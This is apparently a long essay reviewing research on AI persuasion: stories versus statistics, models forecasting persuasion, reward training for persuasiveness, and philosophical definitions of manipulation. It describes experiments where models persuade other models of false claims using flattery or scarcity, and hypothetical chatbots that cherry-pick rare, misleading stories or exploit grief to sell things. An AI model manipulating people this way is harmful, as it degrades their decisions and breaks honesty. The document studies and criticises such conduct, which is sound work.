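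This figure is weak evidence about how models choose between stories and statistics, because the randomly assigned prompt usually fixed the strategy. A model told to use stories could pick a character to suit the participant's age, but it was not supposed to switch to statistics. Only the basic and mega prompts left that choice to the model. The models without personalisation could also read everything the participant typed, so the 0.43 points measure the added effect of giving the model a file on the participant. Other studies of personalisation gave the model more freedom.

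Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that difference may come from answering the listener's objections. But a seven-turn conversation also has room for many more facts, so the difference doesn't measure how much adapting to the listener helps.

### Stories about health

In human research, stories have the best chance of persuading people on health topics. AI experiments on health are smaller and address different questions. In *Can AI tell good stories?*, Chu and Liu (2024) had ChatGPT write its own versions of human-written stories from earlier research, based on descriptions of them. In three experiments, the AI versions often absorbed readers as much as the human ones and were about as persuasive. According to Hölbling and colleagues, one experiment measured support for a policy among 348 people and another measured intentions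 among 386.

These results make it less likely that stories did badly in the political experiments just because AI cannot write them. But writing a good story is different from telling one in pieces during an argument about tax. Both groups also read stories, so the experiments did not test whether figures would have persuaded them more. Despite these results, Chu commented in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* that AI writes coherently but is still weaker than people at writing engaging stories.

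Readers generally argued back less against ChatGPT's versions than against the human ones. Part of the usual appeal of stories to a persuader is that they reduce the urge to object, and they lose that advantage if people also argue less with an AI that gives them facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest something like this about the expert experiments, where long and rapid messages may have left listeners little opportunity to think of counterarguments. But they also note that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, while the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders, which casts doubt on this explanation.

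Readers who were told that an AI wrote a story became less absorbed, argued back more and agreed less with its message. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Perhaps a label damages stories more than arguments, since readers can accept a trial result from a machine but may not care about a character it made up. If so, that would be another reason for an honest chatbot to use statistics instead of stories. To test this, researchers would need to put the same label on a story and a statistical message about the same vaccine.

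Other experiments with AI and health did not measure persuasion itself. In two of the meta-analysis's comparisons, participants only rated how effective GPT-3's vaccination messages seemed, and people often misjudge what persuades them. *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026) studies AI-written health stories for older adults and measures empathy, but a reader could empathize with a character and still not follow the health advice.

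*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) uses "narrative" to mean a written explanation of an AI's prediction. Its 320 participants guessed whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income, and most also read an AI's reasons for its own guess. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. The study provides evidence about how explanations influence choices, but it did not compare stories with statistics.

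### Outside paid experiments

Nearly all of these participants were in paid online studies, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect would appear elsewhere. Sceptics mainly argue that people outside a study would give the AI less attention. In the expert experiments, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long talking to an AI about the tax system. Hackenburg and colleagues made this point themselves in 2025, calling it perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. They have since added that messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each person.

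However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The participants in the 2025 experiments were paid, but they could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. They had all agreed to join a study, though, and people who would never do so might respond differently.

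The effects also fade. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. The researchers recontacted the listeners from the expert experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the Save the Children experiment received a new offer of £1, and their donations showed no lasting difference either. A chatbot that someone uses every day could renew its influence, but these experiments did not test repeated persuasion on the same subject.

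Rahmani and colleagues suggested that the main strength of stories in film and radio is attracting an audience. If attention is the real limit on persuasion, stories might also help chatbots by keeping people in the conversation, but the 2025 experiments give this idea little support. In the second set of conversations, participants sent an average of 6.7 messages to models that told stories and 6.4 to models that gave information. They sent the most, about 7.5, to models that used deep canvassing, which was the least persuasive of the eight prompts.

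## Whether AI systems fit their evidence to the topic and the listener

In most of those experiments, the prompt fixed the evidence style, so the models had little chance to choose it strategically. A model might predict people's reactions well and still write the same way for everyone, or it might vary its style widely out of habit. Training might improve its predictions, change its habits or do neither.

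### Forecasting what will persuade

The best evidence that models can predict persuasion comes from asking them to forecast the results of experiments on people. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer in each condition, and used the differences between conditions as forecasts. These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering published results.

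*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of r = 0.85 for an earlier version of the project. That is very high, but it covers experiments on many subjects, and a model can do well across them by telling strong treatments from weak ones. Choosing between a story and a statistic about the same vaccine is harder, because the average difference between them in the meta-analyses is about r = .1 or less.

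Megastudies, which test many treatments side by side, are closer to the persuader's situation. In 15 of these, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 also overestimated the effects in the main archive about twofold. This overestimation need not change which message ranks first.

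Models seem to be worse at predicting who will respond to what. *LLM Social Simulations* reports low correlations for differences between demographic groups, such as gender and ethnicity, and for field experiments. *The AI interviewer* describes a similar weakness in GPT-4. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, and it reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. A main effect would be that stories raise intentions, and an interaction would be that they do so more among people who struggle with numbers.

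A persuader can choose a style for a topic by predicting average effects, but to choose one for a listener, it must predict interactions. The 47 percent figure may slightly understate GPT-4's ability to predict them, because interactions are also hard to establish with real participants, and some of the original findings may have been due to chance. Many of those findings may also have concerned combinations of treatments rather than types of people.

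*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), which uses messages about climate change, warns that a model can simulate people's responses realistically without being able to estimate how much a message changes them. Suppose a message raises a reader's support for a policy from 60 to 63 on a 100-point scale. A model that predicts 60 with or without the message is never off by more than 3 points, yet it misses the entire effect. The reader's age, party and country may be enough to predict the initial 60, but a persuader needs to know how much the message will raise it.

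Later work suggests that models can also forecast results outside surveys. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models economists' preregistered study plans and compared the forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. Across 3,068 results from 39 papers, the forecasts were substantially more accurate than guessing zero or using the average effect from other papers. However, these studies tested economic interventions, and neither Vivalt nor Ashokkumar and colleagues report how well models predict the difference in effect between a story and a statistic.

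### Finding out what a listener thinks

A chatbot usually starts a conversation knowing little about the other person. The doctor could ask the mother whether she doubts the vaccine or just hasn't found time to book. Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires "theory of mind". Moore, Cooper and colleagues tested whether models can use this ability to persuade in a game called MindGames (*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, 2025).

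The persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal raises or lowers three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The listener cares about some of these, knows only some of the proposals' effects, and initially prefers C. The persuader knows everything about the proposals but wins only by revealing the right facts. A listener who learns two particular facts will switch to A, while one who learns everything will choose B. Revealing facts at random works at most 7.5 percent of the time.

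In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the listener knows and wants, while in the other the persuader has to ask. The first listener was a scripted bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts. When persuaders could see what the bot knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of its games and people won 22 percent. When they had to ask, people won 29 percent and o1-preview did not reliably beat chance.

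In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the bot with people. Some played a role with assigned values, while others used their own values. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Listener | People, listener's mind hidden | o3, listener's mind hidden | People, listener's mind shown | o3, listener's mind shown |
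|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 failed in the same way as o1-preview. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, even in the hidden version of the role-playing game, where it had to find out what the listener wanted. In that version, o3 asked about the listener's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and revealed 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 times and revealed 1.9.

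The human listeners made o3's task easier. They could mention what they wanted without being asked, and they could go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, which the bot never did. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts o3 revealed in these games would have won over the bot only 2 percent of the time. This resembles the political experiments, where models that supplied many facts but had little information about their listeners still persuaded them.

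Some of these figures are rough. The 94 percent comes from 18 games, and Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because the listener's first choice did not match their stated values. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so its failure with the bot may no longer be typical. The game tests which facts a persuader reveals, so it gives no advantage to one who realises that a listener would prefer a story.

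### How models argue by default

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do when nobody asks them to persuade. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative, emotional or full of anecdotes. Another model labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies.

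The topic made a clear difference. Appeals to logic appeared in 76 to 82 percent of replies on the other three topics but were much less common on mental health, where 53 percent of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20 percent overall. The emotional-engagement rule would predict such a shift, but so would ordinary politeness, because people comfort someone who says they are depressed whether or not comfort would change that person's mind.

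The user's style mattered much less. Appeals to logic were the most common technique whether users argued, vented or told anecdotes. Factual questions raised the use of evidence by about 12 percentage points, and users who told anecdotes received more compliments. A model that adapted its evidence to listeners might have answered anecdotes with stories, though a simulated user's style is a weak clue to what would persuade a real person.

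Poungpeth and colleagues also collected the most popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. Only 23 percent of these appealed to logic, compared with 69 percent of the models' replies. Testimony from ordinary people, the label closest to narrative evidence, was about 8 percentage points more common in the human replies. So the models were not simply copying how people on Reddit discuss these topics. They may have learned the style from more formal writing, or from post-training. Models from different developers differed noticeably in style, which suggests that training matters. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards logic and evidence, and Qwen3 towards encouragement and positive emotion.

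When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the models mostly intensified their usual style. Appeals to logic rose by another 8 points, and replies that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21 percent to 4 percent. The labels are less reliable for rare techniques, on which the two human annotators agreed less often. The researchers did not measure whether any reply persuaded anyone.

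Models respond to at least one fact about the reader, their gender. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. In one example, Llama 3.3 told a brother that learning a language could be "a game-changer" for their careers, and told a sister that it would be a chance to spend time together. Across the models, messages to women tended to contain more emotional appeal and warmth, and messages to men more logical appeal and directness. Another model scored the differences, and human annotators recognised the same pattern in a sample from Llama 3.3.

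This is adaptation to the listener, but it is easier to explain as copying than as a prediction of what will persuade them, because the differences match common stereotypes about how women and men talk. There is also little reason to think the differences make the messages more persuasive, since Blumenau and Lauderdale found that British men and women largely agreed about which political arguments were persuasive. Pauli and colleagues did not test which messages worked better.

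The pattern largely held when GPT-5 mini wrote in 15 other languages. The language also affected the style, and Japanese messages were more formal and polite than English ones. This difference could again come from the model's training text, so it does not show that the model had worked out what persuades Japanese readers.

### Defaults that do not persuade

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* that the strategies models commonly use by default often don't work, which suggests that models don't choose them for their effect. In the tests, one model tried to convince another of a false claim, such as that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, when the correct answer was Munich. The researchers tested four models on 1,919 claims, first without naming a strategy and then with instructions to use each of 11 strategies,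 such as flattery, repetition or an appeal to authority.

Ju and colleagues describe the strategies the models chose for themselves as repetitive. Llama 3.1 was the most repetitive, relying on the quality of its arguments in 1,357 of the 1,919 cases. Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 spread their choices more widely, but both used flattery most. Flattery was a poor choice, because all four models succeeded less often when the researchers told them to flatter than when they had no named strategy.

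The best strategy depended on the subject. Ju and colleagues divided the claims into four groups: people, geography, culture and everyday life. In the three smaller models, no strategy came first in all four groups, and the researchers concluded that no single strategy suits every case.

That conclusion makes adaptation sound more valuable than their figures suggest. Using the best strategy for each group would have raised the success rate over using the best single strategy by about 0.6 points for Llama and Falcon, 0.9 for Qwen and nothing for GPT-4o. By contrast, using the best single strategy everywhere raised success by 8 to 13 points over naming no strategy. Even the small gains from adaptation are probably overestimates, because the same results were used to choose the best strategies and to measure their success. A persuader who chose a strategy for each claim might gain more.

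### Training a model to choose

Ju and colleagues then tried to teach the three smaller models to choose for themselves. They used direct preference optimisation, a training method that works with pairs of replies. For each of up to 3,000 claims, they paired messages that had convinced the listener model with messages that had failed. Training made the persuader more likely to write messages like the successful ones. Claims on which every strategy worked, or none did, could not be used because they provided no such pairs.

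If the training had taught the models to choose well, they should have become more persuasive when left to pick their own strategy. Llama's success rate rose from 29.0 to 30.2 percent and Falcon's from 68.1 to 69.6, but Qwen's fell from 44.4 to 40.8. With 1,919 test claims, the two rises could easily be due to chance. Ju and colleagues report that the method significantly improves persuasion, but most of the larger improvements came when the prompt named a strategy, so the models may have become better at carrying out instructions without becoming better at choosing. For example, Llama's success rate rose by nearly 13 points when it was told to use flattery.

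The models' choices changed somewhat after training. Falcon used flattery 343 times, down from 566, and framing, which had worked better, 343 times, up from 229. Llama barely changed. Its most effective strategy was scarcity, or suggesting that something is rare or running out, yet it used scarcity in only 22 cases, up from 8. These totals don't show whether a model matched its strategy to the claim. Training could have reinforced a style in Falcon, replacing one fixed mix of strategies with another regardless of the claim.

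Cheng and You (2025) based their approach in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender decides what to reveal to a receiver who understands the sender's motives and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose 20 of 100 investment funds are good, and a client buys a fund only if it has at least an even chance of being good. An adviser who reveals nothing sells none, and one who reveals which funds are good sells 20.

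But the adviser could announce a policy of recommending all 20 good funds and 20 of the bad ones. The client then knows that a recommended fund has a 50 percent chance of being good, and buys all 40. The client is not misinformed about the odds. They give each recommended fund a 50 percent chance of being good and the other 60 funds no chance, which still averages to 20 percent. Partial disclosure can therefore work better than silence or full disclosure, even on a perfectly rational listener.

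Cheng and You tested this by having one model argue for a claim taken from online debates while another reported its position on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive sender, moved the listener by an average of 1.27 points over three rounds of argument, compared with 0.23 in a single message. The stronger senders also varied their messages more from round to round. Cheng and You interpret this as adaptive disclosure, but a model that just avoided repeating itself would produce the same result.

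In the theory, the adviser's policy works because the client knows it in advance, but in the test the model sees its instructions and writes a message without first announcing any rule. The results match the theory only in part. Bayesian persuasion predicts the largest gains when the listener is undecided and smaller ones when the listener already agrees, but Cheng and You found that gains were generally larger at medium to high levels of prior agreement.

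The researchers then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many messages and is adjusted to favor those that earn a reward. The reward was how far a message moved the listener model. Over three rounds, the average movement rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also had a larger effect on two listeners it had not trained on, rising from 1.34 to 1.67 for Mistral and from 0.80 to about 0.86 for Qwen.

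So rewarding a model for persuasion can make it more persuasive to other models. This does not show that the model learned to treat listeners differently, because a single style that works on all of them would earn the same reward. Cheng and You classified the strategies in the models' messages and found that evidence, credibility and impact were the most common for both small and large models.

Neither training experiment used human listeners. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the listener model had changed its position reasonably in 149 transcripts. The choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before any training, the small Llama model used the same kind of arguments on both listeners but moved Mistral six times as far as it moved the Llama listener. If models differ from each other this much, success in persuading them is poor evidence about people.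 Cheng and You also cite earlier research in which models' persuasiveness scores did not match human judgements well.

### Information about the listener

Researchers have measured the benefit of personalisation with human listeners, but their results conflict. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites findings that messages tailored to people's personalities or values could outperform generic ones, and that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents. The best-known examples are by Matz and colleagues (2024) and Salvi and colleagues (2025), which Pauli and colleagues cite as evidence that personal information can make models more persuasive.

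Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) and Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little or no benefit from tailoring political messages in the two studies mentioned earlier. Argyle and colleagues also tried a more interactive approach, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). The later estimate of 0.43 points from Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations is closer to the results of these two studies.

Part of the conflict may come from what each study compared. A model that beats human debaters may owe its success to writing quickly and knowing many facts, so measuring the value of personal information requires comparing the same model with and without it. The results also depend on the quality of the generic message, because tailoring can improve much more on a dull leaflet than on the best argument a model can write for everyone. According to *Sensed but Not Told*, the studies that found little benefit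 used strong generic prompts.

The topics and the outcomes measured could also explain some of the difference. Personality may affect which phone advert appeals to someone more than it affects their view of immigration. A style can also change how people feel about a chatbot without changing what they do. In the experiments on charitable giving described in *Sensed but Not Told*, emotional language and the chatbot's apparent personality affected trust and empathy, but did not consistently affect donations. In their meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues call for systematic tests of personalisation.

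Even a clear benefit from personalisation would not show that models gain by choosing between stories and statistics, because personalisation can change a message's content without changing its evidence style. If the doctor tells the mother about a six-year-old girl instead of a boy because the mother has a daughter, or gives her the trial figures for six-year-old girls, the doctor has tailored only the content. The doctor would tailor the evidence style by switching from the story to the figures because the mother seems to distrust stories.

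Most personalised messages probably mix the two. When Llama mentioned careers to the brother and time together to the sister, it changed both the reasons for learning a language and the emotional tone. To separate the effects, researchers could give some listeners a story that matches their circumstances and others a story that doesn't, and do the same with statistics. They could then estimate how much of the persuasive effect comes from a relevant character or figure and how much from the right kind of evidence.

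### Connecting predictions to choices

Models can forecast the average effects of many messages on people, and they vary their rhetoric with the topic and the recipient's gender. But no study described here shows that a model picks a style because it forecasts that the style will have a bigger effect on the listener. Models may already do this in some conversations, especially since the newest ones are far more capable than GPT-4 and o3. Operators could also set this up by having one model draft a story and a statistical message and another predict which would persuade the listener more.

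An experiment on people could test both possibilities. Researchers would give a model some information about each listener, ask it to choose between a story and a statistic, and then randomly assign the listener to receive either its choice or the alternative. If the model chooses well, listeners who receive its choice should change their views more than those who receive the alternative.

If statistics persuaded everyone better than stories did, a model could pass this test by always choosing statistics. Researchers would therefore also need to compare its choices with always using whichever style works best overall. To check whether the model used the personal information, they could give it another listener's details in some conversations and see whether its choices became worse.

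## When choosing evidence for its effect becomes manipulation

Suppose an operator has one model draft a story and a set of figures about a vaccine. Another model predicts that the story will move a particular mother more, so the chatbot tells her the story, which is entirely true. Some people would call this good communication and others manipulation. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the ones they have proposed give different answers in cases like this.

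Most of these definitions contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may explain the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same conversation.

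### Five accounts of manipulation

Most people would call guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, even though the person on the receiving end does think about what to do. The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason, which the philosopher Robert Noggle reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), is therefore a very strict test. Subliminal advertising would clearly meet it if it worked as well as people imagine.

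Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation has the opposite problem of including too much. It would cover graphic pictures of the damage smoking does, asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, and wearing a smart suit to an interview. We could avoid this by treating suitable emotions as part of reasoning, but then we would have to say which emotional appeals are suitable, which is nearly the same as saying which ones aren't manipulative.

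In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that norms apply to beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Nagging is hard to explain on this account, because a parent who gives in and buys a nagging child a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such cases, arguing that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake.

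Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. They worry more about people's autonomy than about the money people might lose. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Nagging is also a problem for their definition, because it isn't covert.

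The philosopher Michael Klenk drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. On his account, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to do what the manipulator wants. He originally called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan very carefully. His example is a person who shares fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not be trying to make anyone believe a falsehood, but whether the news is true plays no part in their decision to share it.

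El-Sayed and colleagues define AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people think or do, works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They distinguish this "process harm" from "outcome harm", which is any harm that follows from the decision. A mother who is manipulated into vaccinating her daughter suffers process harm even if she is much better off as a result. A perfectly rational argument for a healthier diet can still cause outcome harm if the person develops an eating disorder.

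### The argument against strategic choice

These accounts suggest a short argument that strategic choice of evidence is always manipulative:

1. A strategic persuader picks a style of evidence because it will move the listener.
2. The style that moves the listener most may not be the one that informs them best.
3. Influence is manipulative if the persuader picks it without regard to whether it informs.
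4. So picking a style of evidence strategically is manipulative.

The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A bad reason may therefore serve the manipulator even better than a good one.

As it stands, though, the argument is invalid, since a persuader can pick a style because it works and also care whether it informs. The conclusion follows only for a persuader who picks a style solely because it works, and a persuader can choose strategically without doing that.

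Suppose a chatbot has three true messages for the mother. The trial figures would move her 8 points towards vaccination, and the figures together with the story of the boy on the bicycle would move her 9. The story of an unvaccinated child who died of the disease would move her 14, but it doesn't mention that such deaths almost never happen. A chatbot that simply maximises the effect would tell her about the death, even though this would mislead her. Another chatbot might also choose strategically, but first discard any message that would leave her with a false picture. It would then give her the figures and the story of the boy, the more effective of the two remaining messages.

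In the notation used earlier for the gain from adaptation, one chatbot chooses the style s with the largest e(s, c) among all styles, and the other chooses only among styles that would inform this listener adequately. The restriction lowers the maximum e(s, c) by 5 points here. It has no effect when the most effective message is also honest and representative.

Teachers choose examples for their effect all the time, but the effect they want is understanding. A teacher might explain fractions with slices of pizza because the last class understood them that way. A doctor talking to a mother about vaccination wants her to understand, but also wants her child vaccinated. A doctor who tells her a story about a vaccinated child to help her grasp what "no serious side effects" looks like in practice is doing what the teacher does, but a doctor who tells it because mothers who hear it ask fewer questions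 is not.

Defenders of strategic choice sometimes reply that every message has some style, so nobody can object to a persuader picking the most effective one. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive than when they hear that 10 percent die, and even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. Noggle answers that some influence is unavoidable, but this doesn't make every deliberate use of it acceptable. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

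### Whether statistics inform and stories only move

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an unstated assumption that statistics inform people and stories only move them. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption, which implies that every switch from figures to a story gives up information for effect.

The trial figures show how often children fall seriously ill, but the mother also needs to know what an ordinary sore arm is like for a six-year-old and whether he will want to go to school the next day. Emotion can also belong in good reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues cite arguments that rational deliberation properly uses relevant emotional information, so a frightening description of a frightening disease may just be accurate.

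The mother also gets the trial figures through testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something because somebody said so. She didn't count the 20,000 vaccinated children herself. Philosophers have disagreed since at least David Hume about whether listeners need independent grounds for trusting a speaker, but either answer would apply equally to the figures and to what she hears about the boy. The figures have a practical advantage, since she could look them up.

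Whether statistics are the better evidence depends on the question. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, of whom only 499 had paid, so it is slightly more likely than not that any given spectator sneaked in. Few people think a court should make a spectator pay on that basis alone, but many would accept the word of a witness who saw him climb the fence. The mother, however, wants to predict how her daughter will react, and for that the trial is clearly the better guide.

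How the persuader found the evidence may matter more than its style. Suppose the mother is unsure whether the vaccine makes 1 child in 100 ill for a week, or 20 in 100. If she meets a vaccinated child at random and the child was fine, that should reassure her a little, because it was 99 percent likely at the lower rate and 80 percent likely at the higher one, a ratio of about 1.24. If the child was ill, that single case should worry her a lot, because it was 20 times as likely at the higher rate.

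Now suppose a doctor with thousands of patients looks for a child who was fine. The doctor will certainly find one whether the risk is high or low, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the story should not change the listener's mind about the risk. The story is still true and may show the listener what a normal recovery looks like. Selection can make statistics similarly uninformative. If every trial of a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success, then 20 trials have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one apparent success. A persuader who quotes only that trial is giving a real figure, but it provides very little evidence that the drug works.

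Figures can also fail to inform because the listener can't use them. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguing in technical language the audience can't understand is manipulation masked as rational persuasion. A chatbot that answers a worried parent with hazard ratios and confidence intervals may look careful but leave the parent no better informed.

The suspicion of stories is still partly justified. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that a story can make an audience feel they understand what happened by bringing their emotions to a satisfying close, even if it doesn't explain why anything happened. And if absorption in a story makes people less able to object, it bypasses their reasoning. The evidence for this is weak, though, because absorption explained very little of the advantage of stories in Oschatz and Marker's meta-analysis.

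A style of evidence can be more persuasive without being more informative, and the reverse. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most effective prompt called for facts, which at least looks like the informative choice, though this doesn't show how many of the claims were true. Since stories and statistics usually differ little in their average effect, a persuader who always used the more informative style would normally lose little persuasive power. The greater temptation is probably to pick an unusually frightening story or a trial with unusually favorable results.

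### Whether indifference is enough

Klenk would presumably accept that influence is manipulative when the persuader ignores whether it informs, since this is close to his own definition. Other philosophers require more. According to Noggle's survey, Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that *deliberately* fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo requires an intention to make people respond badly to the reasons they have. A persuader who would be just as happy to use good evidence has no such intention. Marcia Baron's view is closer to Klenk's, since she requires only that the persuader aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it.

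The interview suit is a problem for the indifference view. An applicant who wears it only to make a good impression, without asking whether one day's clothes show anything about their work, seems to meet Klenk's definition, but calling them a manipulator would be strange. Klenk could reply that everyone expects applicants to dress up, so the suit gives the employer a small reason to hire them, or that this is manipulation, but trivial and harmless.

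An indifferent persuader can also happen to choose good evidence. Suppose a salesman who would say anything to close a deal tells a customer something true, typical and useful because it sells. The message is unobjectionable and does the customer no harm, but we can still criticise how the salesman chose it. Some of the disagreement between the accounts arises because Klenk defines manipulation by how the persuader behaves, while El-Sayed and colleagues define it by what the output is likely to do to the listener.

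The difference matters less for a system that talks to millions of people. A persuader who looks only at effect will eventually meet a case where the misleading message works best, and will use it. Persuading people this way at scale is therefore hard to defend on any of the five accounts, even if most of the individual conversations are harmless.

A behavioural test could show whether a model's choices are indifferent in Klenk's sense. Researchers could give the model a patient's story and randomly describe the patient's experience as typical or very rare, while always saying that the story shifts people's views by the same amount. A model that selects evidence to inform people should use the story less, or add a warning, when the experience is rare. If the model tells the story just as often and in the same way in both cases, typicality played no role in its choice.

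Even a sound argument would show only that strategic choice is manipulative, not that it is wrong. Most philosophers in Noggle's survey reject the view that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. A standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a popular view, manipulation usually counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the vaccine's benefit to the daughter might justify manipulating her mother, but the doctor should still prefer an honest method if one is available. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right.

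### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. The verdicts below come from applying the definitions to cases that the philosophers did not discuss in this form, so a defender of an account might disagree with those in its column.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Hidden exploitation | El-Sayed and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true and typical patient story | No | No | No | No |
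| A true but rare story, told without saying that it is rare | Not strictly | Yes | Yes, if it relies on the listener not noticing | Yes |
| Accurate figures, faster than anyone can check | Perhaps | Only if the listener becomes overconfident | Perhaps | Yes, if it degrades the decision |
| A story for a listener because they are grieving | Perhaps | Depends on whether the grief bears on the decision | Yes, unless the persuader says why | Yes, if it exploits the grief |
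| Different styles for different listeners, same content | No | No | No, unless a style targets a weakness | No |

The table has no column for Klenk's account because the entry would be the same in every row. Klenk counts the choice of evidence as manipulative if the persuader made it only for its effect, but not if they also made it to show the listener a reason. So even a story about a typical case can be manipulative, while a doctor can tell a story about a rare case without manipulation, for example to prepare a family for an unlikely complication.

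As an example of a rare story, suppose an opponent of the vaccine truthfully tells the mother about one of the 12 vaccinated children who fell seriously ill in the doctor's trial. She might then think that this happens often and that the vaccine caused it, when just as many children fell seriously ill after the dummy injection. El-Sayed and colleagues say AI output can be manipulative when it cherry-picks evidence or treats isolated incidents as trends. Adding the figures would correct her false beliefs, but the story might still count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because she could know how rare the illness is and still be unable to think about anything else.

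The fast figures are the hardest case, and the one closest to what AI systems already do. The AI systems that beat elite debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Suppose every claim was accurate. Textbooks also contain more claims than a reader can check, and nobody calls them manipulative. The listener can also scroll back through the chat, look things up or leave. But a listener who can't answer 37 claims may conclude that there is no answer, which doesn't follow. El-Sayed and colleagues' point about unintelligible language seems to extend to this case, since both give the listener reasons in a form they can't weigh. I would look at what happens when the listener asks the system to slow down and concentrate on the most important point, since a system that is trying to inform has no reason to refuse.

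Suppose a man mentions to a chatbot that his wife has just died of bowel cancer. The chatbot could tell him about a widower whose doctors caught his own cancer early, and urge him to book the screening test he has been putting off. Or it could tell him about a widower who found comfort in an expensive holiday, and offer to book one. Both stories target his grief, but the first is about a real danger that his wife's death has reminded him of, and a decision he already faces. With the second, the chatbot uses his grief to sell him something he may not want in three months.

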